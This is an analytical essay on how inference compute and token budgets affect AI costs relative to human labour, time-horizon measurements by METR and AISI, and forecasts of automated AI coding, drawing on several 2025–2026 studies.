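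Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. It was sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes were estimated from only a handful of points. It also cited a much smaller experiment in which a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's chart would reduce the 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold, the same as for inference. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what labs can do now, since they've had two years to improve on o1's methods.

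### What an hour of AI work costs

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asked whether time horizons were growing partly because budgets were growing. If the horizon and the cost per task both triple each year, the cost of AI relative to human labor stays the same. If costs grow faster than that, the record horizons show what is technically possible but not what is practical to use.

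Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. METR had published a chart of how the horizon of several models grew as they spent more on each task. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1. Ord used these lines to mark two points on each model's curve:

- **Sweet spot:** This is where the cheapest such line just touches the curve, giving the model's lowest hourly cost. Before it, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon. After it, doubling the budget buys less than that.
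- **Saturation point:** Here the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Hourly cost on easier terms | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full 1.5-hour horizon |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
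| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |

At face value, a 1.5-hour task would cost $525 with o3 and $180 with a person, and o3 would fail half the time. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and expected practical uses to fall increasingly far behind METR's headline trend.

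Ord was also puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than the others. METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. That weakens the trend a lot, because it comes mostly from o3 and GPT-5. The chart also covered few models, and some of them did not submit answers until the budget had almost run out, which makes it hard to see where their curves flatten.

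### The reply from METR's own data

Ryan Greenblatt objected to this framing in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by Redwood Research. He argued that a job that takes a person ten times as long also costs ten times as much in wages, so an AI that spends ten times as much on it is no less competitive. The AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises as a share of the human cost. Greenblatt suspected that this share mostly hadn't risen during 2025, but he illustrated the point with invented data.

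A longer reply, posted on LessWrong in 2026, tested the idea on METR's individual runs. Its author estimated the cost of each run from the number of tokens and current prices, then divided it by METR's figure for what a human would cost. For each model, the author used successful runs on tasks whose length was within about 25% of the model's time horizon. The typical ratio for recent leading models was about 3%, with no upward trend across generations. Longer successful tasks didn't have higher ratios than shorter ones either.

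The author then asked how fast horizons grow if a company refuses to pay more than a set fraction of the human price. This "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(within the budget, given success) ≥ 50%.

The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of human cost. The tightest cap, $3.75 an hour at Ord's human wage of $120 an hour, excluded some models, but enough of the newer ones remained for the horizon to keep growing at about the same rate.

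Ord got such different numbers from the same organisation's tests because he divides the budget for each task by the model's horizon, and that budget has to be large enough for tasks longer than the horizon. METR works out the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of every length, so succeeding at a few four-hour or eight-hour tasks can raise a horizon that is itself under two hours. In the reply's example, Ord is in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but the budget needed to reach a horizon in that range is over $10.

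The mismatch in length would inflate the hourly cost by only 2.5 times in that example, but the reply found that a method close to Ord's overstated the cost of typical successes by 9 to 64 times in total. The rest presumably comes from using a spending limit, which has to cover the most expensive run that counts, rather than the cost of a typical run. Even so, with updated prices, the method gave $5 to $59 an hour, less than half the human wage for every model.

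The reply has its own weakness because it looks mainly at successful runs. A model probably succeeds at the cheaper tasks of any given length, so 3% may describe an easy subset. Including failures raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on tasks they never solve, but barely changed it for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. The prices are also approximate, because METR recorded only total tokens for most runs and the cost depends on the split between input and output tokens.

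Neither analysis includes the cost of checking the work, which may matter more than the dispute between them. Suppose a two-hour task costs $240 with a human, and a model that costs 3% as much per attempt succeeds half the time. Two attempts cost about $14. If an engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt, that adds $60, about four times the cost of running the model. Most of that extra cost disappears on tasks with automatic tests, which is the distinction Barnett draws.

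The reply is more convincing on the trend because it uses more and newer models and better prices, and it measures what a company would pay. Ord is still right that spending more on one task eventually stops paying off. In July 2026 METR measured this with agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train fastest. Human experts needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents did better than that at first, but their progress levelled off, and people became the better investment after budgets of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone wouldn't have changed the result much.

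### The same ability keeps getting cheaper

Ord's analysis covered models that were at the frontier when released, but the price of matching an older result has fallen quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at 5 to 10 times a year.

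The cost of a given task falls partly because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and find ways to produce each token with less computation. New chips also do more arithmetic per dollar. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

Falling prices make Ord's concern much less serious, even if his numbers are right. At its full horizon, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as a person. If the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it would reach the human level in six to eight months. But benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar work, and there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent.

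The best available performance hasn't become cheap in the same way, because each new model can do something new that people will pay more for. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Demand could also raise the price of older abilities. Clark describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute could become ten times more expensive in the coming years as AI systems compete for it, which would cancel twelve to seventeen months of the price decline that Epoch AI measured.

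## What larger budgets revealed in 2026, and how forecasts moved

Most of the tests behind these arguments gave each model a token budget, a limit on how much text it could read and write in one attempt. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised that limit to see how much the results depended on it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the five main benchmarks. The other two were sets of hacking tasks that AISI had already run, partly with different models. When a run grew too long for a model's context window, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the main benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of those attempts they were told whether each answer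 was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
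| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets were already large. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

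The scoring was also generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When AISI counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it.

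Newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, but didn't always use fewer tokens. They also gained less from splitting a budget between separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. In contrast, o3's expensive ARC-AGI run used its extra compute for more attempts.

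Long attempts have limits too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compared continuing an attempt with starting again. If an agent makes ten independent attempts and a copy of it makes one, the odds are ten to one that the best result is among the ten. That is a 400-point lead on the Elo scale, so fresh attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents improved over the whole range, but eventually continuing the same attempt gained less than that, so starting a new one was better.

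### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* used the hacking tasks to estimate time horizons at 80% reliability. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, so a budget 20 times larger made the horizon about seven times longer.

Long tasks need more tokens even when the agent wastes very few. AISI found this by examining the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 hacking and software tasks. A low cap therefore doesn't affect short tasks but stops long ones partway through, and these count as failures. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have looked incapable of it at a cap of 10 million.

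A weak model would fail such a task under any budget, so a cap mainly lowers the scores of the strongest models and makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

The choice of budget can move a forecast by more than a year and a half. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that rate also holds for the past year's models, a 60% steeper trend means doubling about every 2.9 months. Consider a forecast of when models will handle a 167-hour task, which is about a month of work. Starting from 2 hours at the slower rate, reaching that length takes 6.4 doublings, or 30 months. Starting from 14 hours at the faster rate, it takes 3.6 doublings, or between 10 and 11 months.

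The earlier date assumes that budgets keep growing, because 50 million tokens would be far too few for a month of work. The required growth rate is unclear. AISI says token use rises with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean long tasks cost no more per human hour than short ones. But its examples rise much faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. The time horizons also suggest a faster rise, since tasks seven times as long took 20 times the budget. If that pattern is general, AI gets more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer, contrary to what the reply to Ord found in METR's runs.

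There are other reasons to be cautious about the 14-hour estimate. The agents learned when they had succeeded, which real attackers may not always know. AISI, quoted by METR, has also said that success rates without the 2.5-million cap are too high to calculate a horizon, so the longer estimate probably rests on a few hard tasks. The horizon may be much longer on software that is easy to check. Redwood Research guessed in March 2026 that it was between a month and several years at 50% reliability, if the AI's budget matched what a human would cost.

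### More training still helps at every budget

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla tested whether developers could use larger token budgets to replace some training. He grouped models by their training compute and the number of tokens they used on public benchmarks, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Within every half-year period he examined, extra tokens brought diminishing gains, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

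Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of the exchange rate needs correcting. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude and says it agrees with the 2023 estimate. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is only 1.16 orders of magnitude.

A smaller model also uses less compute per token. Under the square-root relationship from 2023, a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third as much compute per token. The 14.4-fold difference in tokens then becomes a 4.6-fold difference in compute, or 0.66 OOMs. That would make inference a better substitute for training than either he or Villalobos and Atkinson thought.

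I wouldn't read much into 0.66 either, since it comes from one score on one benchmark. Developers now train much smaller models for a given amount of training compute than they used to, so the square-root relationship may no longer hold. The groups also mix older and newer models, so some of the apparent benefit of training compute may come from better methods.

A cleaner comparison uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On an easier benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token. So on hard tasks, extra inference seems to help more when a model has had more training. That fits AISI's results and counts against Ord's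 example, in which inference alone raises a 10²⁴-FLOP model to the level of a 10²⁷-FLOP one.

### Giving an agent and a person the same money

METR's time horizon works best when a model stops improving well before it has cost as much as a person. The evaluator can then set a generous budget without worrying about the exact amount. If the score keeps rising as the budget grows, the result depends on the budget the evaluator chooses.

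In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for such cases, called the expenditure horizon. Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches with x dollars and s_H(x) the score a person reaches with the same money, including the cost of any experiments. The expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

Suppose a person can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500. An agent makes it 1.2% faster for the first $1,000 and then finds nothing more. A person would need $3,000 for the same speedup, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. The best plan would be to spend $1,000 on the agent and then hire the person, which saves $2,000 over using the person alone.

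This method uses the whole curve of score against cost, so the agent's score doesn't have to level off by a particular point, but the human curve does have to overtake the agent's eventually. METR thinks this is true of current agents, which tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

In METR's trial on NanoGPT, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and had horizons in the thousands of dollars. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared these horizons with METR's estimate of $250,000 for all the human work on the project, and noted that METR hadn't tested newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

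If agents beat people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the measure stops working. METR says that if this happened across frontier AI research, AI research would be automated by many definitions.

### What moved the forecasts

Several forecasts estimate the date of a similar point. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

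The model starts from METR's time horizons. It uses a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and extrapolates the trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. It adjusts for slower growth in inputs such as chips and investment, for AI speeding up AI research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

The definition of an Automated Coder depends partly on cost, because a company wouldn't give up its engineers for an AI that did the same work at a ruinous price. One critic, citing Ord, suggested that an Automated Coder might exist in 2031 but be too expensive to deploy until 2035. One of the model's authors replied that, under their definition, it would arrive in 2035, and that before then there would only be a very expensive way to get the same abilities.

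That leaves a gap in the model, because METR's trend has no such condition on cost. If horizons had grown mainly because developers were spending more per task, extrapolating them would give too early a date. The same author agreed that a slower trend would then be appropriate, but thought a large majority of the relevant recent gains had other causes. On METR's chart, GPT-5 got past two hours, while GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about ten minutes and could not have matched GPT-5 with any practical amount of extra inference.

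This convinces me that bigger budgets alone didn't produce the trend. They may still have contributed a lot, because GPT-5 also needed many tokens to reach two hours. But the reply to Ord found no upward trend in cost relative to human labour, which makes it less likely that the forecast depends on unaffordable spending.

Other assumptions matter more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter that sets whether successive doublings get easier. METR's alternative model has eight parameters instead of 33.

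The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time horizons with a faster trend, and new models, including Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

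Inference scaling is not among the stated reasons. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that accounts for a little over six months, or roughly a third of Kokotajlo's shift, and it comes from a judgement about what the job requires. Test-time compute could have contributed to the rest, since a faster trend in horizons includes any gains from models working for longer. The update doesn't separate those gains from the effects of better training, and the gpt-oss comparison suggests that it may not be possible to separate them cleanly.

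A later update from the AI Futures Project in 2026 shortened the forecasts slightly again and relied less on time horizons. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. In the simple version of this method, the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

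Extrapolating time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

Uplift may depend on test-time compute more directly than time horizons do, because an engineer can get more done by running more agents for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which no company could sustain for long. If some of the growth in uplift comes from increased spending on agents, uplift should grow more slowly once that spending does.

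The later update also forecasts a somewhat slower takeoff, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before software improvements take effect. A larger inference budget avoids that delay but requires enough chips.

### Whether there are enough chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. These chips made up about 40% of the total supply of AI computing power. With short requests, they could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 input tokens per request, as in some long sessions with coding agents, they could produce only 500 million.

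Epoch AI put possible demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, a rough estimate because the available figures mix tokens from large and small models. There was plenty of capacity for ordinary chat, but perhaps not for long agent sessions. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, so demand would nearly triple relative to capacity each year. Epoch AI expected the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which were improving quickly.

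By November the outlook for supply was better. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it could offset a 100-fold increase in compute per task in about three years (4.6³ is 97). At May's rate of 3.4-fold, it would take nearly four. Ord's hundredfold cut in the number of copies would be temporary if the compute needed for each task stayed the same.

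Growth in capacity would take about two years to offset AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. But if developers also raised budgets 4.6-fold each year to attempt longer tasks, the larger budgets would use all of the new capacity, and the number of tasks that could run at once wouldn't grow.
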